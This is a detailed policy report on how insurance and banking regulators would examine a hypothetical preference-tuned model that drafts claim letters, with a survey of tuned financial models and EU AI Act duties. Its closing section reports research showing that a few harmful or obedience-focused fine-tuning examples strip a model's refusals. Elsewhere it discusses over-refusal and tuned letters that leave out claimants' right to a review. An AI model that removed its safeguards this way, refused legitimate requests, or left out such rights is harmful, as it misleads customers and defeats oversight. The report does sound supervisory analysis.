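In December 2023 the NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers. Regulators who issue it expect each insurer to keep an AIS Program, a set of written controls for AI systems that make or support decisions in regulated insurance practices, including claims. The program covers risk management, internal controls, systems and data from outside suppliers, and governance, with senior managers answerable to the board. How strict the controls are should depend on the risk to consumers, which the insurer judges by the decision at stake, the possible harm, how much people are involved in the final decision, how well it can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on third parties.

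A bulletin explains how a regulator reads existing law, so this one creates no new offence. It rests mainly on two NAIC model acts, on unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement practices, which most states have enacted in some form. The claims act applies directly to the invented insurer's letters. It prohibits insurers from knowingly misrepresenting policy provisions to claimants, and from denying a claim without promptly giving a reasonable and accurate explanation. In the NAIC's version, such conduct is an improper claims practice if it is flagrant and in conscious disregard of the law, or frequent enough to indicate a general business practice.

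Frequency matters a great deal for a tuned model. An adjuster who once forgets to explain a denial has probably not created a business practice. But if a model writes 200,000 letters a year and omits the explanation from 2% of them, the insurer would struggle to call the 4,000 omissions a lapse.

About half of US states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part by April, and several others were considering similar measures (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*). Insurers in the remaining states still have to obey the claims statutes. The bulletin mainly changes what an insurer should be able to show an examiner.

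### Exhibits A and B

To help examiners check those controls, the NAIC has drafted an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of four optional questionnaires called exhibits. Examiners can use it on its own, in financial examinations, or in market conduct reviews, which look at how an insurer treats customers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the supplement is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law. This account follows draft 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) presented to its working group on AI at the end of August.

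In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses, and how many it recently introduced, in each of thirteen areas of business, from marketing to reinsurance. It also counts the models with direct consumer impact and those with material financial impact. Each count has separate columns for generalized linear models (regression formulas that insurers have long used to set prices), generative or agentic models, and everything else. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary of changes explains that the columns are separate so that an examiner who sees that an insurer uses only one type of AI can ask fewer questions afterwards. But generative and agentic models share a column, so a "1" in the claims row could mean a model that drafts letters or one that pays claims.

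The hypothetical insurer first has to decide whether its model has direct consumer impact. The definition covers systems that augment or automate human decisions and could create final outcomes for consumers, such as claim denials. It applies less to back-office tools whose output no consumer sees. The insurer's model probably meets the definition, because customers read its output and a customer who never hears of the review may never get the extra payment. The insurer could argue, however, that the adjuster has already made the decision and the model only writes it up.

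Examiners can also ask for a model inventory that lists each model's use, inherent risk, consumer impact and financial impact. Draft 5.0 defines an AI model as a component of an AI system that learns from data. A reward model that screens live drafts fits that definition, but one used only during training isn't a component of any system in use, so the insurer could leave it out of the inventory. Banks seem to be in much the same position under SR 26-2.

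Exhibit B covers the AIS Program and has a narrative version and a checklist version. In the narrative version, the insurer has to say whether someone independent of development validates and tests the systems it builds itself. The checklist has sixteen headings, from privacy to staff training, and none covers independence, so an examiner concerned with independence should use the narrative version. But the insurer could still truthfully answer yes if a colleague from another team had tested the model against labels from the same raters used for tuning. Effective challenge requires expertise and the standing to get the model changed, as well as independence.

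Another narrative question fits the letter model better. For systems with direct consumer impact, the insurer describes whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. If an insurer reports full human review but also says it halved its claims correspondence team, the two answers are hard to reconcile.

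In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group that the most consistent answer he received about governance was "a human is in the loop." He said he mostly heard this in conversation rather than in documents. He suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. The invented insurer could answer with a log of adjusters' edits, which would be better evidence than its policy telling adjusters to review every letter.

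### The claim-letter model in Exhibit C

Exhibit C collects details of high-risk models in use. The table fills it in for the invented insurer, combining some of its fifteen fields.

| Information requested | Invented insurer's answer | How well the question fits |
|---|---|---|
| Name, purpose, type and start date | Claim Letters 3.2; drafts letters on home claims; generative; 1 September 2026 | Easily, although a new version every quarter soon makes the answer out of date |
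| Who developed it, and whether the insurer can modify it | A mix: an outside publisher's base model, tuned in house; the insurer can modify it | Well |
| Risk class | High | The insurer sets the criteria |
| Risks to consumers | May misstate a policy term or omit the right to a review | Well |
| Limitations | Home claims in English only | Well |
| Automates, augments or supports | Augments | Arguable |
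| Testing, validation and monitoring | Agrees with raters on 82% of 500 held-out pairs; lawyers found no serious fault in 400 sample letters | Poorly |
| Date of last test | 20 August 2026 | Easily |
| Effect on financial statements | None directly | Easily |
| Review for legal compliance | Lawyers compared the 400 letters with state claims law | Well |
| Regulatory action over the model | None | Easily |

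The risk class determines whether an examiner sees any of this. If the insurer rates the model "moderate" because adjusters approve its letters, Exhibit C does not cover it. An examiner who suspects the rating is too low can ask for the risk assessment behind it. In draft 5.0, the regulators say they are interested in inherent risk, the risk before any controls, so human review should not lower the rating they see.

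"Augments" is also debatable. The draft defines a system that augments as one that suggests an answer or advises a person making a decision, and a system that supports as one that provides information without suggesting a decision or action. A finished letter looks like a suggested answer, though the insurer might prefer "supports", which sounds safer.

The form fits a tuned model worst on testing. The draft gives drift, accuracy, unfair discrimination and performance degradation as examples of what an insurer might test. The 82% in the invented answer measures only agreement with the raters, though it looks like accuracy. A model that learned the raters' preference for draft B more closely would score higher and omit the review from more letters.

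The lawyers' sample is better evidence because it uses a standard independent of the raters' judgement, but it can't rule out many serious faults. If 400 randomly chosen letters contain no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 0.75%, using the usual 95% confidence limit of three divided by the sample size. At 200,000 letters a year, that would be 1,500 letters with serious faults. The form has no field for sample size, so an insurer that had read only 40 letters could give the same answer.

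### Exhibit D has no row for preferences

In Exhibit D, the insurer reports which types of data a model uses, how it uses them and where they come from. The exhibit has 25 rows in Draft 5.0. Its instructions cover training and test data as well as live inputs, so the 5,000 preference pairs are relevant only to the extent that they contain the listed types of data.

| What the invented insurer used | Where it goes in Exhibit D |
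|---|---|
| Customers' addresses | Geocoding |
| Earlier claims on the home | Loss experience |
| Bank details in claim files | Personal financial information |
| Storm reports | Weather |
| A customer's request for large print | Reasonable accommodations |
| Raters' choices between two drafts | No row |
| Reward rubric | No row |
| Who the raters were and how often they disagreed | No row |
| Labels produced by an LLM judge | No row |
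| Text used to train the base model | No row |

Every named row describes a customer, a property or its surroundings. Those rows suit a pricing model, where an examiner may suspect that education or location is a proxy for race. A preference label records the insurer's own judgement about how to treat customers, which such a list was unlikely to capture. The invented insurer could complete the exhibit honestly without disclosing that its raters preferred letters that left out the review.

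An examiner could get around this by using the last row, which covers "other" data elements that the regulator specifies. Writing in "preference labels, rater instructions and reward rubric" could get useful answers without changing the form, but only an examiner who already knows how preference tuning works would think to do so. An insurer could also volunteer the rubric in its Exhibit C answer on testing, although it has little incentive to.

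The draft's definition of a third party is more helpful because it includes any outside organisation that provides AI-related services, data or other resources. That covers the publisher of the base model, a labelling contractor and the supplier of an LLM judge. Examiners reviewing how an insurer oversees third parties can therefore ask about the people who wrote the labels, if those people work for an outside organisation.

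### The twelve-state pilot and the industry's objections

Insurers' trade groups heavily criticised the pilot before it began. In a joint letter quoted in JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*, they said they were "significantly concerned about the lack of detail and guidance". The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), in its comments on *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), asked for a targeted, streamlined tool that would protect confidentiality. Lawyers also saw a risk that the pilot could influence what examiners look at later, and Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* described it as in part "a de facto early exam-style inquiry".

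Regulators went ahead but kept revising the text. In December 2025 they held a long session to discuss each part with the industry and make live edits on screen, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that regulators at that point expected ten insurers to take part in the pilot. It began in March 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some states used the exhibits in examinations already planned, while others sent them as separate questionnaires.

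Several changes in draft 5.0 respond to the complaints. Under the draft, examiners should cite their legal authority and the relevant confidentiality statutes when they request information. They may accept answers the insurer has already given to another state, and they should tailor the exhibits to the examination. The draft also says that the questions about AIS Programs are not meant to create new requirements. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*, however, presented the September changes as broadening the pilot.

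The objection about complexity is weak for an insurer with one letter model, which could finish the forms in a few days, but stronger for an insurer with hundreds of pricing models. Confidentiality is the more serious concern for preference tuning. If raters write that they chose the letter that omitted the review because it would reduce appeals, the file would be very useful to an examiner and just as useful to a claimant's lawyer. An insurer that doubts its state's confidentiality protections might stop recording reasons.

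It is unclear whether the NAIC adopted the Supplement in the autumn. The working group planned to take comments on draft 5.0 for 30 days in September and on a sixth version for 14 days in October, and then to consider a seventh for adoption at the Fall National Meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) listed that meeting for 14–17 November in Dallas. No report of a vote appears to have surfaced by early December. Until the outcome is clear, insurers should treat draft 5.0 as a guide to what examiners are likely to ask and expect some of the wording to change.

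### New York, Colorado and the European Union

Some regulators have written AI rules of their own, and the invented model falls outside more of them than one might expect.

The New York Department of Financial Services' Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (July 2024) covers AI systems and external consumer data used in underwriting and pricing, so it does not apply to a model that writes claim letters. If it did, the insurer would have to check for unfair discrimination by looking for disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups, asking whether a legitimate, lawful and fair reason explained them, and searching for a less discriminatory alternative. That would be a sensible test for the letters anyway. The insurer could compare how often customers in different groups receive a letter that mentions the review, and retune the model if the gap has no good explanation.

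New York's ordinary claims regulation does apply, and it requires certain denial letters to include a set statement about taking the matter to the department. The reward rubric should treat that statement as an absolute requirement. The department may go further later. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the department has asked firms about consumer-facing agentic AI, including how they use data and train their systems. The letter model might count as consumer-facing agentic AI if the insurer let it send letters without an adjuster's approval.

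A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers' underwriting, pricing and claims management, but only where they use external consumer data, such as credit scores or social media activity, or models that rely on such data. The state's governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, at first applied only to life insurers but has also covered private car and health insurers since October 2025. The hypothetical insurer sells home insurance and tuned its model on its own claim files, and either fact puts it outside the regulation. A car insurer that put credit data into the prompts would be covered and would need board oversight, documented testing and monitoring, an inventory that tracks model versions, and regular reports to the state's Division of Insurance.

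The most relevant guidance for the tuned model is the opinion on AI governance and risk management that the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published in August 2025. In it, EIOPA interprets existing insurance law for national supervisors, covering AI systems that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. In insurance, the Act's high-risk category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so AI systems used for claim letters fall under the opinion.

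Under the opinion, an insurer assesses the impact of each system and applies controls in proportion to it. For the letter model, this would mean treating claimants fairly, explaining outcomes in terms they can understand, giving them a way to seek redress, and training the staff who oversee the drafts. The insurer should also ensure its training data are complete, accurate and appropriate, and keep records detailed enough to reproduce the model. Preference pairs are training data, so a European supervisor would have good grounds to ask for the pairs, the raters' instructions and the rubric. The supervisor would still have to decide what "accurate" means for a label that records a preference.

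More rules may follow. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and mechanisms to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). California is surveying insurers on their governance and suppliers, with replies due on 30 December (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Connecticut's proposal would matter more to the invented insurer because it covers claims.

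### Harm to customers and harm to the firm

SR 26-2 measures model risk by financial harm, while the NAIC bulletin is about harm to consumers from unlawful insurance practices. A claim letter that hides a review is therefore close to the centre of what the bulletin covers.

The contrast is weaker in the Supplement, because regulators wrote it for financial examinations too. Draft 5.0 defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change, and inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting. The NAIC also removed the phrase "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers" from the definitions and added a definition of direct consumer impact. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that insurers in the state will also have to assess how AI could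 affect their finances.

An invented example shows how much the measure matters. Suppose 1% of the letters, or 2,000 a year, wrongly omit the review, and one in ten of the customers who receive them would have asked for it and won another $1,500. Together, those 200 customers lose $300,000 a year, which the insurer keeps. That is far below a materiality threshold of $5 million, but the model should still appear in Exhibit A because of its direct consumer impact. The form has a single blank for the threshold at the top, however, and an insurer that applied it to every column might leave the model out.

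The consumer test is also limited, because Draft 5.0 defines an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" as an AI decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. If a state requires insurers to mention the review, draft B breaks the rule and meets the definition. If the state doesn't, draft B may be lawful even though it leaves the customer just as uninformed.

At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance department contrasted a chatbot that misleads a customer with an AI agent that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims records. He considered the chatbot's error fundamentally correctable because a person at the insurer could give the customer the right information. That works when somebody notices a false statement. Draft B contains no false statement for the customer to query, so the insurer's complaint log, which examiners can ask about under Exhibit B,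 will probably contain no complaint about it.

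## What financial firms have tuned and what they reported

Examiners can ask a firm how it tested a tuned model, but everyone else depends on the little that firms choose to publish. Most well-documented financial language models come from suppliers that used supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning. The main public cases of preference tuning come from an Indian payments operator and the technology arms of two banks. None of them involves a bank's own staff choosing between letters to customers, as staff at the invented bank do.

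### FiMI Banking

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, the country's instant payment system. India's banks depend on NPCI, though it isn't a bank itself. Retail Banker International reported that NPCI built its FiMI Banking model by further training Gemma, Google's family of open models, on Indian retail banking scenarios so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

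NPCI's technical paper of September 2026 reports that preference optimisation raised the share of out-of-scope requests the model refused from 52% to 80%, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised the model's performance on edge cases from 0.509 to 0.718.

For the invented bank, the refusal figure is probably the most useful number published. Suppose 1% of its 200,000 letters a year, or 2,000, raise something the model should pass to a person, such as a threat of suicide. The model would draft replies to 960 of them at a refusal rate of 52%, and to 400 at a rate of 80%. A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too many requests of every kind, so the figure means little without the share of ordinary requests it refused.

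NPCI released two benchmarks with the model. One has 799 scripted conversations across six areas of retail banking and measures safety, actions and the appropriateness of replies. The other has 1,000 tasks in 50 groups, with a second model playing the customer. Tasks in the same group are probably similar, so a validator would learn less from them than from 1,000 unrelated tasks. All the data are synthetic, which protects customers but doesn't show how the model performs with real ones. Still, a bank can rerun the tests itself, which gives it a better starting point for independent validation than most suppliers offer. HDFC Bank, one of India's largest lenders, will work with NPCI on the next stage of development.

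### The technology arms of two banks

KBTG, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank, was using DPO two years earlier. For *THaLLE* (2024), its researchers tried supervised fine-tuning and DPO on 9,426 questions from mock Chartered Financial Analyst exams, then tested the models on 1,247 questions from later years. *Thai Financial Domain Adaptation of THaLLE* (2024) reports that a model trained with continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO scored 72%, 72% and 84% on the three levels of Thailand's investment consultant exam. Exam questions, like FinDPO's labelled news, have set answers, so these preferences involve no view about how to treat a customer.

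*T-pro 2.0* (2025), from T-Tech, part of the same group as the Russian lender T-Bank, gives a much fuller account of its preference data. T-Tech started from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It trained a reward model on synthetic comparisons between several models' answers, discarding pairs where the verdict depended on which answer came first. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to each of 100,000 instructions. The reward model scored the answers, and T-Tech paired the best and worst for each instruction to use in DPO.

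T-pro 2.0 scored 91.1 on a Russian chat benchmark, against 84.0 for Qwen3-32B. The team also changed how the model splits Russian words into tokens and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from preference tuning. T-pro is a general-purpose model, and its benchmarks cover general knowledge, chat and reasoning but nothing specific to banking. A bank using the same method could generate 100,000 preference pairs without its complaints team reviewing any of them.

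### Suppliers that used supervised fine-tuning

Backbase, which sells software to banks, has a model in use at more than 40 financial institutions. Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, describe how they tuned Gemma 3 12B to answer customers' questions from a bank's own documents. Their 98,648 training examples included 17,795 in which the documents did not contain the answer and the correct reply was "I don't know". (The paper puts these at 22% of the training mixture. They are 18% of the total, and 22% is their ratio to the other examples.)

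The team tested the tuned model on 258 questions, some unanswerable, from three institutions. It declined to answer 12.0%, compared with 4.3% for untuned Gemma and 20.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. So a developer can teach a model to refuse more often without preference pairs. It is less clear whether the model refuses the right questions, because only 56% of refusals were correct in a closely related version.

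The tuned model did best on answer quality, scoring 6.21 out of 10 against about 5.7 for each of the other two. The scores come from JudgeLM, an LLM judge. The team had already used JudgeLM to filter a large part of the training data, so the tuned model had learned from answers that JudgeLM rated well. Untuned Gemma did better on citation quality and on a measure that combines correctness with coverage. The team attributes Gemma's citation score to the fact that it tends to cite passages whether or not they are relevant.

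In a sample of 3,297 real customer queries at a large US credit union, the share resolved without a human rose from 77.4% to 84.5%. Satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison was with the supplier's previous model, so untuned Gemma might have produced much of the same improvement.

Dragon LLM, another supplier, built five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) report in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* that they trained on about two million examples, just over half of them financial. They had a large model filter some of this material against written criteria but did not train on preferences between replies. All five models got better at expanding financial acronyms, but results on other financial tests were mixed.

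In Britain, Aveni developed FinLLM with help from Lloyds Banking Group and the building society Nationwide. Aveni's *Aligning LLMs to Financial Services* describes supervised fine-tuning and lists DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback as plans. Its *A Year of FinLLM* (2025) still lists preference-based alignment as future work. It also reports that a small FinLLM model found 93% of the moments of customer vulnerability in recorded calls, while GPT-4o found about two thirds.

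Aveni (2026) announced in June that Nationwide had become the first organisation to deploy FinLLM outside Aveni's own products and was still testing compliance uses. Staff at both lenders had helped to check outputs and challenge assumptions during development. These checks are the closest thing to independent validation in these accounts, but they do not qualify because the lenders also helped to shape the model and Nationwide backed the initial investment.

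| System | Builder | Base model | Preference tuning | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiMI Banking | Payments operator | Gemma | Yes, plus verifiable rewards | Public benchmarks and evaluation sets |
| THaLLE | Bank's technology arm | General instruction-tuned models | Yes, DPO | Reported exam scores |
| T-pro 2.0 | Company in a bank's group | Qwen3-32B | Yes, reward model and DPO | Public model |
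| FinRAG-12B | Supplier | Gemma 3 12B | No | Reported results; no independent validation described |
| LLM Pro Finance | Supplier | Llama 3.1, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 | No | Two of the five models are public; no independent validation described |
| FinLLM | Supplier, with two lenders | Several | Planned as of November 2025 | A public part of its benchmark |

Consultancies and IT firms offer similar models. EY tuned Llama 3.1 8B on circulars from India's central bank and on industry data, and Infosys' *Banking SLM* describes a small language model for banks.

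### Customer letters and insurance claims

*Human Preference Alignment in Financial Advice* reports the research closest to the invented bank's problem. The researchers asked people to rate the clarity of real descriptions of financial products, generated 25,000 variations, and used a clarity classifier as the reward model for a language model. The resulting text was easier to understand. Readers also differed in what they found clear, so a bank's choice of raters could matter a good deal. The invented bank's draft B, which is clear but incomplete, might score very well with this reward model.

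There is even less evidence for insurers. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on millions of past warranty claims to recommend what a claims adjuster should do next. About 80% of the recommendations they evaluated were nearly identical to the records. One of the researchers works at PCMI, a supplier of warranty software, and warranties are a borderline form of insurance. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the models learned to repeat past decisions, fair or not. An insurer that tunes a model on its staff's preferences between claim letters would have no obvious published example to follow.

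Firms may well be doing more than they disclose. Banks normally keep validation reports confidential, and some work in Asia may be public only in local languages. But the available evidence isn't enough to establish how common preference tuning is in finance, whether it produces fairer letters than a good prompt, or even whether any insurer has tried it.

### Why tune an open model

Two of the usual reasons for tuning an open model, privacy and control over versions, apply equally to running one untuned with a good prompt. Hardship letters contain details of debts, illness and divorce, and a bank that runs a model on its own computers need not send them to an outside company. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the supplier of a hosted model may change or retire it.

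The case for tuning therefore depends mainly on the model's behaviour. *FiMI* (NPCI, 2026), which describes an earlier NPCI model for payments, reports that NPCI first tried prompting a general-purpose model. That model repeatedly mishandled terms such as UMN, the number that identifies an automatic payment. Its answers also varied from one run to the next, and every change to a workflow meant rewriting the prompts. NPCI then trained Mistral Small 24B on financial text and synthetic conversations, with no preference stage. The resulting model beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version by 87% on using payment tools, and UPI's customer help service now uses it.

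Firms could also tune a model for tone. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) found that fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to beat a system prompt at producing a conversational style. The study's sponsor sells software for deploying tuned models, and the experiment did not involve finance, so the result is at most a reason for a bank to run its own trial. Writing 100 examples would take little work.

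Cost is a weaker argument at the invented bank's scale. Katerenchuk and colleagues spent $1,800 on training and put the running cost at about $0.001 a query, against $0.02 to $0.05 for GPT-4.1. Their running cost is based on 10,000 queries a day, which implies about $10 a day for the processor. The invented bank drafts only about 550 replies a day. At $10 a day, it would spend $3,650 a year, or nearly 2 cents a letter, while the hosted model would cost $4,000 to $10,000 a year. Both figures are probably too low because letters are longer than chat answers, but a saving of a few thousand dollars would be too little to pay someone to maintain the model. The bank could also get the same saving on running costs from an untuned Gemma.

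### The case against tuning

Prompting may achieve most of what a firm wants, and a bank can edit a prompt in an afternoon. In Aveni's safety tests, one FinLLM model averaged 62.3, slightly below the 63.7 of the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding a safety prompt raised FinLLM to 67.7, and safety fine-tuning raised it to 69.4, so the prompt produced about three quarters of the improvement.

A bank can also change the software around the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) finds that such changes affect how well a fixed model complies with banking conduct rules, though the effect varies by model. One of the paper's rules is that customers in difficulty go to the hardship team and are not offered new credit. Software that routes those customers before the model writes anything would be more dependable than a tendency the model learned from preference pairs.

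Tuning can also damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. Caillaut and colleagues gave their models 860 hostile prompts and measured the toxicity of the replies. Training on the same data had roughly tripled one model's average toxicity score and nearly quadrupled another's, while the scores of two others fell by half or more. Even the highest average was low, at 0.07. The builders were surprised and could not say in advance which models would get worse, which should worry a validator. One model's score on a coding test also fell from 0.88 to 0.50. A bank that uses the model to write letters does not need it to code, but would want to know what else had declined.

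Reinforcement learning has also changed the language a model answers in. Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, used it to raise a model's mathematics score by 36 points. But on a test of questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. If something similar happened at the invented bank, a customer who wrote in Spanish might get a reply in English, and the bank would not detect the problem with a test set of letters written in English.

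Aveni warns that too much safety data makes a model decline legitimate requests. At the invented bank, this would send more letters to staff, which is tolerable if the bank has enough staff but bad if customers in arrears wait weeks for an answer.

New general models often make specialised ones obsolete soon after release, as Caillaut and colleagues acknowledge. The hosted models in these comparisons, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are old by the standards of December 2026, so a supplier's claim to have beaten them is little help to a bank choosing a model now. Before collecting 5,000 pairs, the invented bank could give the same few hundred letters to a current hosted model and an untuned open one, with the same careful prompt, and have its complaints staff list what is still wrong with the drafts. If the list is short, the bank may not need to tune anything.

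## What the open base model brings and what tuning changes in it

If the invented bank's untuned drafts have faults serious enough to justify tuning, the bank has to choose an open model and check it twice. The first check covers what the publisher supplied. The second covers how tuning changed behaviour that the 5,000 preference pairs don't cover. Several experiments suggest that these changes can be large.

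### A third-party product without a vendor

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies end SR 26-2 with a part on vendor and other third-party products, including "data, parameter values, or complete models". An open-weight model fits this description because it is a file of parameter values, but SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so the bank would be following this part by choice.

The agencies consider validation of such products an important part of model risk management, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do the work. Sound practice is to understand a product's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose. If a bank customises the product, it should also document, justify and evaluate its changes as part of validation. For the hypothetical bank, this means keeping the preference pairs and training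 settings, explaining why a prompt was not enough, and comparing the tuned model with the base model.

SR 11-7 was more detailed. According to IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management*, it covered due diligence on vendors, ways to validate a model without seeing its code, and plans for the end of a vendor relationship. Much of that depends on the vendor answering questions, and the publisher of an open model may not know that the bank uses it.

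| What the bank would want | Commercial vendor | Publisher of an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Negotiated, sometimes with liability and audit rights | A standard licence, usually without a warranty |
| Notice of defects | The contract can require it | The bank has to look out for reports itself |
| Facts about training data | Often confidential, but the bank can ask | Often a general description only |
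| Access for testing | Usually through the vendor's interface | Complete access to the parameters |
| Control over versions | The vendor may change or retire the model | The bank's copy stays the same until the bank changes it |

The last two rows describe advantages. A validator can keep the original model for years, run any test on it, and run the same test on the tuned version.

European law only partly fills the gap in documentation. Under the EU AI Act, the publisher of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that publishers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These publishers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.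 The Commission acknowledges that an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

A model with a more restrictive licence can therefore come with better documentation. The Commission does not treat a licence as free and open-source if, for example, it requires companies with many users to obtain separate permission. A publisher that imposes such a condition loses the exemption and must give its documentation to firms that build on the model. The invented bank should ask for this documentation before choosing between two models of similar quality.

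### When a firm that tunes a model becomes its provider

The EU AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, usually the organisation that developed it and put it on the EU market. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since August 2026. A bank that tunes a model might worry that it has become the provider of a new one.

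It almost certainly has not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) make a firm the provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative threshold, the European Commission (2025) uses one third of the computing that went into training the original model. For many large language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

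$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training.

Suppose the invented bank's base model has 8 billion parameters and its publisher trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.4 × 10²³. The bank trains on 5,000 pairs of replies. If a letter and one reply total 1,000 tokens and the bank goes through the data three times, it trains on 30 million tokens and uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is about 170,000 times higher. Because $P$ is the same in both calculations, the bank could compare tokens instead, and it would need 5 trillion to reach the threshold.

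If a firm can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The bank's computing is still only about 1/23,000 of the lower figure. Computing used to train a separate reward model doesn't count.

A firm that crossed the threshold would not avoid a provider's duties by keeping the model in-house, because the Commission regards a model as on the market if a firm uses it for internal processes that are essential to serving third parties or that affect people's rights. But the firm would only have to document its own modification and the new training data, unless the original model carried systemic risk, in which case the firm would also take on the heavier duties for such models. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation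 of the Act.

The amount of computing used to tune a model is a convenient but not very good measure of how much a firm has changed it. According to a post on the guidelines in Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, institutions have quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models with fairly small data sets. In safety research, ten training examples have been enough to remove most of a model's refusals. A firm can therefore be far below the legal threshold and still have a model that behaves very differently from the one it downloaded.

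### Which credit and insurance uses are high-risk

A bank that isn't the model's provider may still be the provider of the AI system it builds around the model. Its duties then depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act's high-risk list for finance covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, as well as the life and health insurance uses already mentioned. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples, though the final text may differ.

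| Use of the system | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for consumer loans or mortgages | High-risk |
| Setting a loan's price, without assessing creditworthiness | Outside the credit category |
| Detecting financial fraud | Outside the credit category |
| Helping applicants understand the form | Outside the credit category |
| Handling complaints after a loan decision | Outside, unless the system also evaluates creditworthiness |
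| Assessing risk or setting prices for life or health insurance | High-risk |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for home or car insurance | Outside the insurance category |

The hypothetical bank's complaint replies don't involve evaluating creditworthiness, but hardship requests are less clear. The Commission's draft describes a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations. A model that only writes up a staff member's decision doesn't make that assessment. A model that also read a customer's income and recommended who should get a payment holiday would come much closer to making one, although the draft doesn't discuss that case.

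Combining tasks in one system is risky for the same reason. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* warns that one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk. The burden may be smaller, because the Commission would limit the compliance assessment of a credit-scoring system to its high-risk purpose. Banks already follow strict rules on credit models, and DLA Piper (2026) considers fitting the Act's requirements on top of these rules a key challenge for the sector.

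High-risk duties include risk management over the system's whole life, controls on training data, human oversight and monitoring after launch. In July the European Union postponed them for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by that date comes under them only if its operator later makes significant changes to its design. The amendment does not make clear whether retuning a model each quarter on new preference pairs counts as a significant change. A bank planning to use such a model for credit decisions should get legal advice before relying on an early launch to avoid these duties.

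### How harmless training data weakens refusals

Publishers usually train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether those refusals survive further training. They applied supervised fine-tuning to two models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested the models with 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the publishers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the team calculated the share that scored 5.

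Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten other examples, which contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect on both models tested. A bank is unlikely to train on either kind of data by accident.

The more relevant experiment used Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Training on it raised the share of replies with the worst score from about 5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from under 1% to 16% for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training on helpful answers alone may upset the balance between helping and refusing.

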